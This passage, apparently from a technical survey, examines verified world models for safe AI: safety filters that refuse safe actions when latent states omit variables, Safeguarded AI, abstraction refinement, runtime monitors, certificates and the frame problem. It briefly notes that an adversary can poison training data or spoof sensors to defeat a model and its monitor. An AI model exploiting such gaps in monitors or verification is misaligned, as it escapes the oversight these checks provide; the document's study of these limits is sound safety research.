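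When the latent state omits a safety-relevant variable, a filter with a lenient threshold allows unsafe actions, and one with a strict threshold refuses safe ones. Adjusting the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other, and only better information reduces both. Months without an accident don't show that the filter represents the right variables, because it may just be refusing most of what the robot tries to do.

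### Counting the refusals that a latent state forces

A filter has to refuse more safe actions when its latent state separates safe and unsafe situations less well. Mootz and colleagues measured this separation for the ball and block in their maze, using only recorded actions with labels. Because continuous latent states almost never coincide exactly, the researchers grouped similar latent states and similar actions into cells. Their measure, the overlap, is the share of safe transitions whose cell also contains a hazard, meaning a transition that led to failure.

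Take 100 safe transitions and 41 hazards in three cells:

| | Safe transitions | Hazards |
|---|---|---|
| Cell A | 70 | 0 |
| Cell B | 20 | 1 |
| Cell C | 10 | 40 |

Thirty of the 100 safe transitions share a cell with a hazard, so the overlap is 30%. A filter that makes one decision per cell and accepts no hazard has to reject every transition in cells B and C, including the 30 safe ones.

To prove the general case, let cell j contain aⱼ safe transitions and bⱼ hazards. A filter that accepts no hazard must refuse every cell in which bⱼ is at least 1. The number of safe transitions it refuses is therefore at least the sum of aⱼ over those cells, and dividing this sum by the total number of safe transitions gives the overlap. A filter that refuses exactly those cells reaches this minimum.

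A single hazard can have a large effect on the overlap. In the example, one hazard in cell B makes the filter refuse 20 safe transitions, and a filter allowed to accept that hazard would refuse only 10 in total. The overlap also depends on cell size. Splitting cells never raises it, and it would be zero if every transition had its own cell. It is therefore useful for comparing encoders at the same resolution, but it doesn't limit what a trained classifier can do, since a classifier can treat transitions in the same cell differently.

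### Three ways to use the safety labels

Mootz and colleagues compared three designs in the maze. The encoders received two successive camera images and the ball's position and velocity, but only the images showed the block. Each action consisted of five pushes and counted as a hazard if the ball touched a wall or the block during the pushes or while braking afterwards. The data came from 3,000 episodes of random actions, in which 16.8% of the transitions were hazards.

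- In the plain design, the world model learned without safety labels, and the labels served only to train a classifier on its latent state.
- In the joint design, the world model also had to predict the labels during training.
- In the separate design, a second encoder learned from the labels alone. The planner kept using the original world model, and the filter used the second encoder.

The researchers then gave each design a filter with conformal calibration at δ = 0.02. To test whether the filters took account of the block, they used the 600 scene pairs that differ only in the block's position. In each pair, the same action was hazardous in one scene and safe in the other. They also ran a planner with each filter.

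| | Plain | Joint | Separate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap | 96–97% | 94–96% | 44–46% |
| All hazards accepted | 1.8% | 2.1% | 2.1% |
| Hazards due to the block accepted | 15.3% | 11.6% | 2.9% |
| Scene pairs judged correctly | 0% | 10% | 86% |
| Safe actions refused | 30.2% | 31.8% | 16.1% |
| Planner: reachable goals reached | 39% | 32% | 72% |
| Planner: episodes ending at a wall | 1% | 0% | 6% |
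| Planner: episodes ending at the block | 3% | 1% | 1% |

Without a filter, the planner reached 72% of the goals, but 37% of its episodes ended at a wall and 11% at the block. The separate encoder removed most of these collisions without reducing the share of goals reached. With a filter that had access to the block's exact position, the planner did about as well, reaching 74% of the goals, and 3% of its episodes ended at a wall.

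All three filters accepted about 2% of the hazards, as calibrated, but that figure is an average over every kind of hazard. The plain filter did well on walls, which it could locate from the ball's position, but accepted about 15% of the hazards that the block caused. It also gave the same decision for both scenes in every scene pair. In 484 pairs it refused the action in both scenes, although the action was safe in one of the two. In the other 116 it accepted the action in both, although the action was dangerous in one. The same threshold therefore produced both false safety and excessive refusal, which the calibrated error rate did not show.

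The separate encoder's advantage was largest at strict settings. At δ = 0.002, its filter refused 28% of the safe actions, compared with 67% for the plain design and 64% for the joint one. At δ = 0.2, all three refused about 4%.

The comparison doesn't establish that a separate encoder is always best. It covers one environment, with a single training run for each of the other two encoders. The separate encoder also had a different architecture, and in the planner test its filter used a different classifier. The joint design gave the labels one fixed weight in training, and a higher weight might have helped. The calibration data came from random actions, so the 2% bound does not cover the actions a planner proposes.

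Missing information alone doesn't explain the refusals either. The same small classifier refused 25.9% of the safe actions when it received the exact physical state, including the block's position, which is more than it refused with the separate encoder's output. The exact state contains everything relevant, but the classifier still has to compute from the coordinates what is about to collide.

### Missing from the sensors or dropped by the encoder

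The second encoder could recover the block because the images showed it, but no encoder can recover information that the observations lack. If a colour image looks the same at 70 and at 74 degrees, a filter that relies on it must either intervene early or allow occasional overheating.

Kim and colleagues ran the mutual-information test on the encoder's output, so the low score of 0.221 could mean either that the colour images lack the temperature or that the encoder dropped it. These two cases call for different repairs. Training the encoder with infrared targets left the score low, which suggests that the images lack the temperature.

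In *What Can Latent World Models Know?*, Tan, Xu and colleagues (2026) show how to tell whether information is missing from the sensor data or only from the latent state. In their simulation, a robot finger pushes objects that look identical but differ in mass, drag and stiffness. A network trained to estimate each property directly from the raw sensor data explained 78% of the variation in stiffness, so the data contained that information. A linear probe on a world model's latent state explained none of the variation, even though the model had received the same data, including touch. When the world model also had to predict future touch readings, the probe explained 50%.

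A failed probe still does not prove that the encoder discarded a quantity, as Tan and colleagues point out. Their probes recovered drag much less accurately than the raw data allowed, yet the model's forecasts for gliding objects changed with drag at almost exactly the right rate. The latent state evidently contained the information in a form that a linear probe could only partly recover.

Whether a quantity is missing from the observations also depends on how far back they go. The colour model in the rice task received only three frames of history, and none of them showed the inside of the bottle. If frames from a minute earlier had shown somebody filling it, a model with a longer memory could have inferred that it was full, but only by carrying that information through every step in between.

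## Deciding which variables a verified model must include

Engineers can add an infrared camera to measure temperature, or a longer memory to track what a bottle contains, only after somebody has noticed that these variables matter. A verifier won't reveal the omission, because it checks the specification against only the variables in the model, and a proof can succeed even when an important one is missing. Researchers who work on guaranteed-safe AI agree that nobody can model everything, but they disagree about how much a model can safely leave out.

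### How much a model may leave out

Dalrymple and colleagues write that a world model need not be complete. The detail it needs depends on the specification and on where the AI system will work, and its predictions about everything else may be vague or absent. It must cover the effects relevant to the specification, cautiously where feasible, but the definition gives no test for identifying them, and they can be far from obvious. Dalrymple and colleagues also note that even a perfect model of physical dynamics would not settle whether a molecule is toxic, because that depends on facts about human cells that nobody can deduce from physics alone.

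Joar Skalse, one of the paper's two lead authors, stated the condition more precisely in an online discussion, saying that the model only has to predict the variables that matter for the specification, and only for the range of outputs the AI system may produce. He was answering a critic who thought the plan required a model that could predict as well as the AI system itself. The critic then asked whether predicting even these variables would be as hard as predicting the whole world, since anything can affect a safety variable indirectly. Skalse replied with examples of proofs that people already produce. Cryptographers prove a protocol unbreakable, under stated assumptions, without modelling its users. Programmers prove that a program will finish within a fixed time without predicting its inputs, and engineers prove that a bridge will withstand an earthquake of a given magnitude without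 modelling the climate.

These examples work because somebody has limited what the outside world can do to the system. The program's input may be anything of the permitted form, and the earthquake may be anything up to the stated magnitude, so the proof holds wherever they come from. If the limit is wrong, the proof no longer guarantees how the real system will behave. Attackers have recovered secret keys by measuring how long a computer took to encrypt messages, which the proofs about those ciphers didn't rule out because they had no variable for time.

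Skalse concedes that more ambitious specifications need more detailed models. Proving that a chemical is harmless to swallow, for example, would require a computational model of the human body that doesn't yet exist.

Another objection in the same discussion is that caution doesn't make up for a world model that lacks the relevant knowledge. Suppose an AI system writes software and the specification forbids exploitable flaws. If the world model can't distinguish flawed code from sound code, the only cautious option is to reject all code, much as the colour-only shield refused most pours. Distinguishing them may take nearly as much skill as the AI system has. The objection seems right for specifications about subtle properties of the system's output, but much less so for one such as "never send data outside this channel".

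### Learned groupings and loose bounds

Other critics doubt that verifiers can handle models of this size. Model checking, in which a program works systematically through the states a model can reach, either runs out of computing time or has to merge states first, in which case the result depends on how well somebody merged them.

David Dalrymple, the paper's other lead author, answers such critics under the forum name davidad. In *All of davidad's Comments + Replies*, he agrees that verifying a real system involves merging its infinitely many states into finitely many groups, and expects these groupings to be "mostly if not entirely learned". But he thinks a verifier can still compute a sound limit on the probability of failure in finite time, although the limit may be too loose to be useful.

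The technique davidad recommends, the interval Markov decision process, shows how a bound can be sound and loose at once. Instead of one probability for moving from one group of states to another, the model has a range that covers every state in the group. Suppose a delivery robot takes 50 steps to cross a hall. Near a doorway, the chance of a collision is at most 0.001 per step, and elsewhere it is zero. If one group covers the whole hall, its range runs from 0 to 0.001, and the verifier has to assume the upper end at every step:

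1 − 0.999^50 ≈ 4.9%

If a second grouping separates the five steps near the doorway from the rest, the limit falls to

1 − 0.999^5 ≈ 0.5%

Both limits are correct. Choosing a bad grouping costs precision and computing time, but not soundness.

This holds only relative to the detailed model from which the groups come. In davidad's plan, people first build that model with AI assistance, in a form they can understand, and the learning comes afterwards. If a learned group merges states that differ in some variable, its ranges have to widen to cover the difference. But the ranges don't widen to account for a variable that the detailed model lacks. The problem is worse for a model learned directly from data, since there may be no readable original to compare it with. According to an article from the University of York, operating assumptions and safety constraints often remain outside learned world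 models.

If a bound is too loose, the AI system goes unused, an outcome davidad calls "a flop rather than a foom" ("foom" is slang for runaway growth in AI capability). In the same replies, davidad gives the whole plan only about a 30% chance of working in time and doesn't expect existing model-checking methods to scale unless AI helps search for proofs. Such help has since become much more plausible, and Ammann's thesis for the Safeguarded AI programme depends on it, but faster proof search doesn't fix the omission of a variable from the model.

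Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that the record so far should make us sceptical. Nobody has proved that DNA synthesis machines can't be used to make smallpox, or that drones can't crash. Such proofs would be worth a great deal of money, so if they were remotely practical, we should be able to name several. Ammann's thesis partly answers this with seL4, a formally verified operating system core that withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a crewed helicopter. But the proof covered only the software, not whether the helicopter would stay in the air. Hatfield-Dodds's talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* (2024) is milder, endorsing formal verification as one method among several but objecting that many papers claim too much for it.

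### Relevance depends on the wider system

When a model is already written, it is easy to compute which variables are relevant. The verifier starts with the variables in the specification, adds every variable that directly influences one of them, then adds every variable that influences those, and continues until it finds no more. It can drop the rest without changing the result. Computer scientists call the variables it keeps the cone of influence.

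Suppose a warehouse robot must not collide with anything. A collision depends on where the robot and the forklifts are. The forklifts' positions depend on their drivers' orders, the orders depend on which lorries have arrived, and their arrival depends on motorway traffic. The colour of the parcels affects none of these, so a verifier can leave it out of the model.

The procedure requires knowledge of every influence on a listed variable, including influences from variables not on the list. An engineer can therefore use it to shrink a model that is already complete enough, but not to find out what an incomplete model lacks. If the engineer never thought of forklifts, the procedure won't add them to a model of the robot and the shelves. Judging which variables are relevant requires knowledge of the wider system, even though that judgment was supposed to make such knowledge unnecessary.

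In practice the circle is often less tight, because crude knowledge of the wider system can be enough. An engineer who knows that a locked gate keeps all vehicles out of an aisle doesn't need a theory of forklifts, lorries or motorways. One who knows that nothing in the building moves faster than three metres a second can leave most of the building out of the model. Skalse's examples escape the circle in this way, but somebody still has to establish that the gate stays locked.

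The AI system can also make new variables relevant. Dalrymple and colleagues mention that human drivers may drive more aggressively around autonomous cars once they get used to them. Before such cars were on the road, drivers' familiarity with them could not cause accidents, so a model fitted to earlier traffic would not need to include it.

### A shortcut without forklifts

*Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (Delgrange, 2026) describes a delivery robot that has trained mostly in a warehouse's main corridor. The robot then finds a shortcut it has rarely visited. Its world model predicts that the shortcut is safe, but the robot has never seen the forklifts that use it.

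Suppose the shortcut is a straight aisle 20 metres long and the robot drives at one metre per second. The model tracks the robot, the shelves and the workers. No worker ever entered the aisle in the recordings, so in the model an empty aisle stays empty. The verifier shows that the robot's distance from every object in the model stays above zero for all 20 seconds. This correctly proves that the route is collision-free in the model, but the proof relies on the aisle staying empty.

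Two seconds after the robot sets off, a forklift enters at the far end at 3 metres per second. The robot has covered 2 metres, so 18 metres separate them, and they approach each other at 4 metres per second. They meet after another 4.5 seconds unless one of them brakes.

Suppose instead that the specification mentions only collisions with workers, so hitting a forklift would not violate it. The model must still include forklifts, because a worker may step into the aisle to let one pass in the main corridor. When that happens, a proof that relies on a model without forklifts fails, even though the forklift never touches the robot. An auditor who checked that the model included everything the specification mentions would not find the omission.

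Recording more trips helps, but even hundreds of recordings can miss a rare event. If each robot trip has an independent 1 in 500 chance of a forklift using the aisle, the chance that 300 recorded trips contain no forklift is (1 − 1/500)^300, or about 55%.

### Images that a generator can produce

Engineers had already met this problem when verifying a controller that steers by camera. *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (Katz, Corso and colleagues, 2021) studies a neural network that keeps a taxiing aircraft near the centre of a runway. A verifier can't usefully require the network to behave well on every possible image, because most arrangements of pixels are noise, and some of them would make the network steer the aircraft off the runway.

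The researchers trained a second network to generate plausible runway images. Its inputs were the aircraft's sideways position p, its heading error θ and two further numbers, z₁ and z₂, which had to account for everything else that makes one image differ from another. With G for the generator and C for the controller, the combined network is

C(G(p, θ, z₁, z₂))

It has four inputs instead of one per pixel, few enough for existing verification tools to handle. Katz and colleagues used these tools to prove that the controller keeps the aircraft on the runway and guides it towards the centre.

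The proof covers every image that G can produce from inputs in the permitted ranges, and no others. If no training image showed another aircraft standing on the runway, G may be unable to produce such an image from any setting of the four numbers, and the proof then doesn't cover how the controller would respond to one. Katz and colleagues state this limit and propose a measure of recall, meaning how well the generated images cover the plausible ones. But recall has to be estimated from a sample of images that somebody chooses. If that sample also contains no aircraft standing on the runway, G can score well without being able to produce an image of one.

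The generator is in effect a model of what the camera might see, and its training images determine which variables it has. Similarly, the warehouse model could not represent the aisle as anything but empty, because the aisle was empty in all the recordings.

### Letting an unknown influence do anything

An engineer who doesn't know what uses the aisle can add one unidentified object to the model and let it enter at any time. The verifier must then check that the robot is safe for every possible movement of that object. The engineer doesn't have to predict lorries or drivers' orders, and the cone of influence ends at the entrance to the aisle.

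The model must still limit how far the object can move from one moment to the next. Otherwise the object could appear on top of the robot, and no route would be safe. Suppose the object can't exceed 3 metres per second. The robot takes half a second to react and another second to brake, and travels 1 metre in that time. The object can cover 4.5 metres, so the robot must detect it at least 5.5 metres away to stop before it arrives. That is easy on a straight aisle, but at a blind corner where the robot can detect objects only up to 4 metres ahead, the verifier will reject the plan unless the robot slows down.

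Even when the proof succeeds, the object may hit the stationary robot. The engineer has to either weaken the specification to "the robot is never moving when a collision occurs" or assume that drivers brake for obstacles. The latter reintroduces an assumption about human behaviour.

The engineer also has to decide where the unknown influence acts. A freely moving object can represent forklifts, dogs and rolling barrels, but not a wet floor, which lengthens the braking distance. Allowing every variable in the model to change arbitrarily at each step would cover the wet floor and everything else, but almost nothing could then be proved. The extreme case is the top level of Dalrymple and colleagues' scale, where there is no world model and the specification has to hold in every possible world. A limit on the force that a controller can command might meet that standard, but a guarantee that the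 robot never hits anybody can't.

### Refining the model after a counterexample

Verifiers for software have long used a method that seems to find missing variables automatically, known as counterexample-guided abstraction refinement:

1. The verifier checks a coarse model that overapproximates a more detailed one.
2. If it finds a route to an unsafe state, it replays that route in the detailed model.
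3. If the route works there too, the plan is unsafe.
4. If it doesn't, the verifier adds the distinction that rules the route out and starts again.

For example, a coarse warehouse model might not record whether a fire door is locked. The verifier then finds a collision in which a worker comes through the door. The door is locked in the detailed model, so the verifier adds a variable for it, and the false alarm disappears. The method is attractive because it adds only variables needed for some proof.

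Refinement works in software because the detailed model is the program itself. In the warehouse, if the detailed model has no forklifts, its simplifications can leave them out too. The verifier then finds no route to a collision, the loop ends at the first step, and the method reports success. Refinement can remove false alarms caused by a model that is too coarse, but it can't correct a false proof, because it starts only when the verifier raises an alarm.

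A counterexample involving a forklift has to come from a richer model, such as the software that schedules the building's vehicles, or from the building itself, where it may be a near miss or an accident. Ammann's thesis proposes infrastructure that stores certificates beside the world models they certify, retrieves counterexamples when a certificate fails, and feeds both into the next round of proof search. This would make it easier to act on a counterexample once somebody has one. The thesis also calls for tools that help people find hidden assumptions.

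### Watching for a world that departs from the model

A critic asked what use a proof is if the world departs from the model. Skalse proposed monitoring for departures while the system runs and switching to a safe mode when one occurs. In Skalse's example, a network learns the rules of chess, engineers estimate how often it gets them wrong, and a verifier proves that a chess-playing program can't lose within a certain number of moves under the learned rules. If one of the network's predictions ever contradicts the actual game, the program stops. Skalse accepts that the program might steer towards positions where the learned rules are wrong, so the guarantee is not absolute.

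Chess is an unusually favourable case. Apart from details such as whether the king has moved before, the board shows everything that matters, and play can stop at any point without harm. In the warehouse, the monitor raises an alarm when something appears in an aisle that the model predicted would stay empty. Its great advantage over a longer list of variables is that nobody had to think of forklifts in advance. But the alarm must come while there is still time to act, and the robot still needs the same 5.5 metres. The monitor also needs an observation that conflicts with the prediction, and a hidden quantity may not produce one.

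The safe mode also needs a guarantee. It takes over when the model has turned out to be wrong, so a proof in the same model that stopping is safe gives little assurance. For example, stopping may be dangerous if the robot is in the middle of a forklift route. Ammann's thesis describes systems in which engineers certify the main controller, the monitor and a backup controller together. This approach helps here only if the backup's proof rests on weaker assumptions than the main controller's. For instance, it might assume only that an unidentified object is present and that its speed is limited.

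Stanford Law School's *World Models and the Validity of the Learned Environment* (2026) points out that an adversary can manipulate the sensors that update a learned model or poison its training data. This is another reason not to trust the observations too far, since someone who can make the aisle look empty defeats the monitor as well as the model.

### Certificates with gaps in them

Delgrange would handle the forklift by having the verifier mark the shortcut as uncertified. The certificate would cover only the parts of the warehouse where the robot has enough experience to estimate the model's error, and the planner would have to stay within them or plan cautiously outside them. The estimates would also determine how far ahead the robot may plan. Similarly, for physics, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that the specification require the system to stay within the conditions under which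 the theory is known to be accurate.

Marking regions as certified or uncertified by how much experience the robot has there doesn't require a list of hazards. The shortcut is uncertified because the robot has hardly been there, regardless of what might make it dangerous. The robot can't use the shortcut until it is certified, and somebody has to gather experience there without a certificate. If it takes 3,000 trips without an incident to put the risk below about one in a thousand, and a supervised robot makes 100 trips a day, the shortcut stays closed for a month. Experience of a place may also cover only some of its conditions. For example, the robot may have driven down the main corridor thousands of times, but always on weekdays when the forklifts were elsewhere.

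Delgrange proposes handling change with adaptive certificates, which the system updates as new data arrive. If traffic shifts and the safety margin shrinks, the verifier can reject a risky change of plan or send the robot to collect more data. These repeated updates make the guarantee harder to state. Suppose the system recomputes a bound every day and each bound holds with 95% probability. Over a year, as many as 18 of the 365 bounds could be expected to fail. To keep the chance of any failure below 5%, each daily bound would need a failure probability of about 0.014%, which would require far more data. In addition, a bound computed from last week's traffic applies today only if the traffic hasn't changed since. Anyone investigating an accident would need to know which version of the model and the certificate was in force. Stanford Law School calls for time-stamped records that connect what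 the system perceived and inferred with what it did.

Delgrange discusses a further safeguard: the robot keeps a set of world models that fit its data and changes its plan only if all of them predict an improvement. This protects against errors that the models don't all share, but if none of them contains a forklift, they will all predict that the shortcut is an improvement.

In the proposal that comes closest to supplying a missing variable, a language model writes a small program describing the changed environment whenever the robot meets something new, such as a blocked corridor. A model checker then tests the program against the specification. The language model's training data includes a great deal about warehouses, so the program might well include forklifts. The model checker can show that the program is consistent and that a plan is safe in it, but it can't check whether the program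 matches the building. Delgrange's paper sets out a research agenda, so we don't yet know how often this loop of writing and checking programs would find the right variable.

### Where ARIA is looking for proofs

The Safeguarded AI programme, which Ammann now directs with davidad as technical adviser, has £59 million and runs until the end of 2027. It originally aimed to provide quantitative safety guarantees for AI systems in the physical economy. It has since moved £18 million from machine learning to mathematical tools and dropped plans for another funding call for applications that combine software with physical processes. Its demonstrations now focus on cybersecurity.

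ARIA attributes the change to the pace of AI progress and the urgency of securing software, not to the difficulty of choosing variables. Still, the change moves the programme to a field where choosing them is easier. People designed computers, so they can list the registers and memory cells a program depends on. Nobody has such a list for a supply chain, and the team on one of the programme's earlier projects, on pharmaceutical logistics, interviewed more than 80 people who work in the industry and built its own library of models of the processes involved.

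Even for software, the list of variables may be too short, so Ammann's thesis calls for proofs that check code against models of the underlying hardware. In an ordinary model of a computer, reading one memory cell leaves every other cell unchanged. But *Flipping Bits in Memory Without Accessing Them* (2014) reports that repeatedly reading the same row could flip bits in adjacent rows in 110 of the 129 memory modules tested.

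## Whether large learned models dissolve the frame problem

An engineer who writes a model of computer memory by hand has to anticipate that reading one row can disturb the next. A network trained on recordings from real memory modules could learn the effect even if nobody had thought of it. Examples like this suggest that large learned models dissolve the frame problem rather than solve it. On this view, the problem came from writing models as lists of sentences, so models that aren't written that way don't have it.

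### Where the claim comes from

The idea is older than deep learning. It was applied to connectionism, a research programme that flourished from the 1980s and models thinking with networks of simple units instead of rules applied to sentences. *Connectionism, systematicity, and the frame problem* (Haselager and Van Rappard, 1998) reports claims that the frame problem was unsolvable for classical cognitive science but easily manageable for connectionism. Its summary doesn't name anyone who made these claims, and the paper rejects the optimism about connectionism. *Cognitive science and folk psychology* (Haselager, 1997) discusses the same hope alongside the philosophy of Paul Churchland, the best-known philosophical advocate of neural networks.

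The philosopher Matthew Brown summarises Churchland's account in *Why We Should Be Reading Paul Churchland Right Now* (Blog of the APA, 2026). On this account, a network's knowledge is a map of similarities in many dimensions, its concepts are dense regions of that map, and thinking turns one list of activations into another. Such a network can fill in a noisy or incomplete input, as people do when they see a half-hidden cup. Perhaps it could fill in the consequences of an action in the same way, without searching through stored sentences. Brown doesn't mention the frame problem, but he argues that Churchland's account should apply to language models too, because the technical changes since the 1980s make little philosophical difference.

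Wheeler (2008), in *Cognition in Context*, attributes the word "dissolve" to the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus's analysis, which blames the frame problem partly on the assumption that internal representations guide intelligent behaviour. This analysis gives little reason to think that learned world models dissolve the problem, because their latent states are clearly internal representations.

Among recent philosophers, Durt, Froese and Fuchs come closest to saying that large learned models dissolve the frame problem. In *Large Language Models and the Patterns of Human Language Use*, they count it among several old debates that philosophers must revisit because of the success of language models. They write that these models seem to know, in a pragmatic sense of "knowing", which facts are relevant in many situations, though not all, and they see no reason why this should stop improving. But they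 don't say the problem has gone away, and they deny that the models understand anything. Hardly anyone seems to have defended in print the stronger view that size and training make the whole problem disappear.

The claim is easier to assess if we divide it into four:

1. Nobody has to write down what an action leaves unchanged.
2. Updating is cheap, because one pass through the network covers every fact at once.
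3. Training gives the model a sense of what is relevant.
4. A verifier may therefore rely on the model's predictions about what stays the same.

A certificate depends on the last of these. No philosopher seems to have defended it explicitly, but an engineer assumes it when running a proof on a learned model without bounding the model's errors.

### Nobody writes down the non-effects

Learned models do save this labour, and they may save more than the work of writing frame axioms. Dennett's 1980s essay *Cognitive Wheels* describes a robot called R1 whose spare battery is on a wagon in a room with a time bomb. R1 pulls the wagon out of the room to save the battery, but the bomb is on the wagon too. R1 knew this, but hadn't worked out that the bomb would come along.

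Dennett finds the same flaw in the assumption behind STRIPS, that nothing changes except what the description of an action mentions. If the description of carrying a plate to the table mentions only the plate, the assumption implies that the turkey on it stays in the kitchen. A designer can fix this by changing the definition of "carry" or "plate", but that creates other problems. A network trained on recordings of people carrying plates needs no such fix, because the food in the recordings moves with the plates. Nobody has to write down the indirect effects of actions, which troubled logicians for longer than what actions leave unchanged.

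Logicians reply that they had already reduced the number of axioms, since Reiter's method needs only one for each property. Learning also replaces the work of writing axioms with the work of collecting recordings, such as ones in which burners stay lit while robots fetch cups. A non-effect that no recording shows is missing, just as it would be if nobody had written its axiom, and the omission is harder to notice.

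A learned model saves people from specifying indirect effects only if it learns those effects. GPT-4 did worst on them in the text games, and the video models lost track of a ball when the box around it moved. Still, it is largely true that nobody has to write down non-effects, though this is a smaller advance than it would have been in 1969.

### One pass covers everything

In Dennett's thought experiment, the designers built a second robot, R1D1, to deduce the side effects of its plans. The bomb went off while R1D1 was still deducing them. It had just proved that pulling the wagon out would not change the colour of the walls, and was starting to work out how many times the wheels would turn.

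The computational aspect of the frame problem, as the AI researcher Drew McDermott called it, is how to compute what an action changes without working through everything it doesn't. Most symbolic programs use what McDermott named the "sleeping dog" strategy. They update the entries that the action changes and leave the rest alone. If a robot stores a million facts and fetching a cup changes five of them, the program writes five entries, and it would still write five if the robot stored a billion.

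A neural network recomputes its whole latent state at every step, so it has to reproduce even the values that should stay the same. Suppose the state has 1,000 numbers and every new number depends on every old one. A single layer then takes 1,000 × 1,000 = 1 million multiplications, even if almost nothing should change.

The defender can say that the amount of computation is fixed and trivial for modern hardware. A million multiplications take a tiny fraction of a second, whatever the action. The sleeping-dog strategy takes little computation only after somebody has settled which entries an action changes. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a robot takes a cup from a cupboard, updates the cup's position and the cupboard's contents, and ignores a spoon that may be in the cup. A network can compute the new positions of cup and spoon in the same pass, without working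 through a list of implications, so it avoids R1D1's predicament. Most optimism about parallel computers was hand-waving when Dennett wrote, as he said, but the optimists turned out to be right about speed, at least.

But the network's computation per update stays fixed only because its state has a fixed size. A thousand 16-bit numbers hold 16,000 bits, whereas a million independent yes-or-no facts need a million. Facts about kitchens are far from independent, so a good encoder can do much better than this comparison suggests. It still has to leave some facts out, and the update takes little computation partly because it doesn't process them. A transformer can keep a longer record, but with ordinary attention, a history 100 times as long means comparing each new entry with 100 times as many old ones.

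Rewriting everything also allows any fact to drift, so the gates and add-and-delete lists described earlier restore, within the network, the sleeping-dog strategy of leaving facts alone unless there is a reason to change them.

One pass through a network is also not always enough. *Moving beyond content-specific computation in artificial neural networks* treats a basic deep network as a large set of trained responses to inputs. Such a network is a good model of what people do automatically, but the paper argues that human-like intelligence needs more. When a language model reasons in writing, it makes a new pass for every word or part of a word, and the result depends on which considerations it writes down. The problem of how much computation is needed then becomes the problem of deciding which considerations are relevant.

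### What the philosophers were asking

The designers' third robot, R2D1, could tell relevant implications from irrelevant ones. While the bomb ticked, it sat outside the room, identifying thousands of irrelevant implications so that it could ignore them. Dennett argues that checking each fact in order to ignore it takes as long as considering it. An intelligent system has to leave most of what it knows unexamined and still notice the facts that matter, such as the presence of a bomb.

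Better knowledge wouldn't have saved these robots. Dennett imagines that R1D1 knows the exact probability of every effect of pulling the wagon, including a probability of 0.997 that the bomb stays on it. The robot would still have to find that one fact among all the others before the explosion. R1D1 has drawn all the right conclusions but can't use them, so Dennett separates the frame problem from the problem of induction, which is about what we may conclude about the future from past experience.

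Jerry Fodor thought the difficulty went as deep as rationality, because almost anything a person knows could matter to almost any decision. The household robot can usually ignore the post when making tea, but not if a letter on the doormat says that the gas company will be testing the pipes at noon. Fodor compared this to Hamlet's problem of when to stop thinking. Fast search doesn't solve it. In the encyclopedia's example, a search engine can find in a fraction of a second every page that mentions both bananas and mandolins, but that doesn't explain how anyone would know to look them up.

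Rules of relevance are hard to write because relevance depends on the task. When the robot takes out a cup, it matters that the cup can now be filled if the robot is making tea, or that a patch of shelf is now bare if it is cleaning the cupboard. Dreyfus argued that such rules never end, and Crease (2019), in *Why artificial intelligence has brought scientists and philosophers together*, retells the argument with a bet on a horse race. A program can weigh the horse's age, its record and the jockey's experience, but sometimes the horse's allergies or the jockey's mood matter more. The programmer can add rules for recognising those occasions, but then needs further rules for recognising when to apply those.

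### A trained sense of relevance

A network has no rules of relevance, so there is no regress of rules. Training strengthens whatever influences improve its predictions and weakens the rest. Suppose a learned world model represents the wagon, the battery and the bomb in Dennett's example. The model predicts the latent state that would result from pulling the wagon, and a value function gives that state a very low score. No component has to pick the bomb out of a list, because the score depends on the whole state.

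Dreyfus had some sympathy for this sort of answer. According to the encyclopedia, he thought the neuroscientist Walter Freeman's work offered a better basis for AI than stored rules, because it described brain states that are shaped by past experience and sort possible responses directly. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) similarly proposes that the values of living things work as relevance filters, so that perception picks out dangers and opportunities and largely ignores the neutral background. In a learned model, the training objective does this filtering, and it can do it badly, as when an encoder trained to predict actions dropped the block that no action could move.

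Haselager and Van Rappard concluded that the frame problem was no less serious for connectionism than for classical cognitive science. They examined "intrinsic" representations, whose own structure mirrors what they represent. In a scale model of a kitchen, for example, moving a toy cup also moves the toy spoon in it, without any rule about the spoon. They questioned whether a network could hold large amounts of intricately structured information this way, and whether the small demonstrations of the time would scale up, although networks seemed a promising way to build such representations because they spread each fact over many units. Haselager had reached a similar conclusion the year before, while also finding the usual pessimism about classical AI unjustified.

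The prediction about size has held up poorly. Durt and colleagues note that GPT-3, with its 175 billion parameters, already produced text that often seemed to show common sense, and GPT-3 is now an old model. The doubt about structure has held up better. CodeLlama marked a cup as "removed" and then left out an identical cup in another place. It had kept the facts but not which cup and place they belonged to.

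The encyclopedia also cites a 2010 article by Richard Samuels for the view that the problem can arise in networks. Samuels's *Classical Computational Models* (2018) explains the underlying difficulty, though only as an objection to symbolic models. Nobody has time to survey all their beliefs before acting, and some philosophers hold that relevance is holistic, meaning that whether one thought bears on another depends on a broad range of background beliefs and intentions. This argument applies even if the beliefs aren't sentences. Whether the letter about the gas pipes matters depends on what the robot plans to do and when, and a network has to be sensitive to that too.

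Attention, which neither side had in 1998, is a good reply to this. In a transformer, any item in the stored history can affect the interpretation of any other, with a practical amount of computation. The model can connect the letter with the plan to make tea, but only if both are in the history. The weights that determine how strongly items affect one another come from training.

Fodor's objection applies to those weights. He was answering people who said that human thinking is limited too, so a machine might simply consider a limited set of facts. Fodor replied that this may be so, but it leaves open where the limit should be. Training sets a limit, but it may not be the right one for a new kitchen, and this is harder to check without explicit rules. Dreyfus complained that Rodney Brooks's early robots "finesse rather than solve" the frame problem, because they responded only to fixed features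 of their surroundings. Language models do much better, since the information that affects their answers depends on the task. A latent world model of the kind that a verifier might analyse is closer to Brooks's robots, because its encoder usually selects the same variables whatever the task.

*Foundations of Artificial Intelligence Frameworks* (2025) goes further, arguing that neither symbolic nor statistical AI gets past the frame problem, because current networks only interpolate between their examples. *Machines of Meaning* (2024) describes a "prediction frame problem" in which language models suit well-defined, static environments but can't keep learning as the world changes. Both papers describe a real weakness, but neither quantifies it. The second paper's claim is also too broad, since WorldEvolver kept learning from its mistakes by adding text to its prompts, without changing its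 weights.

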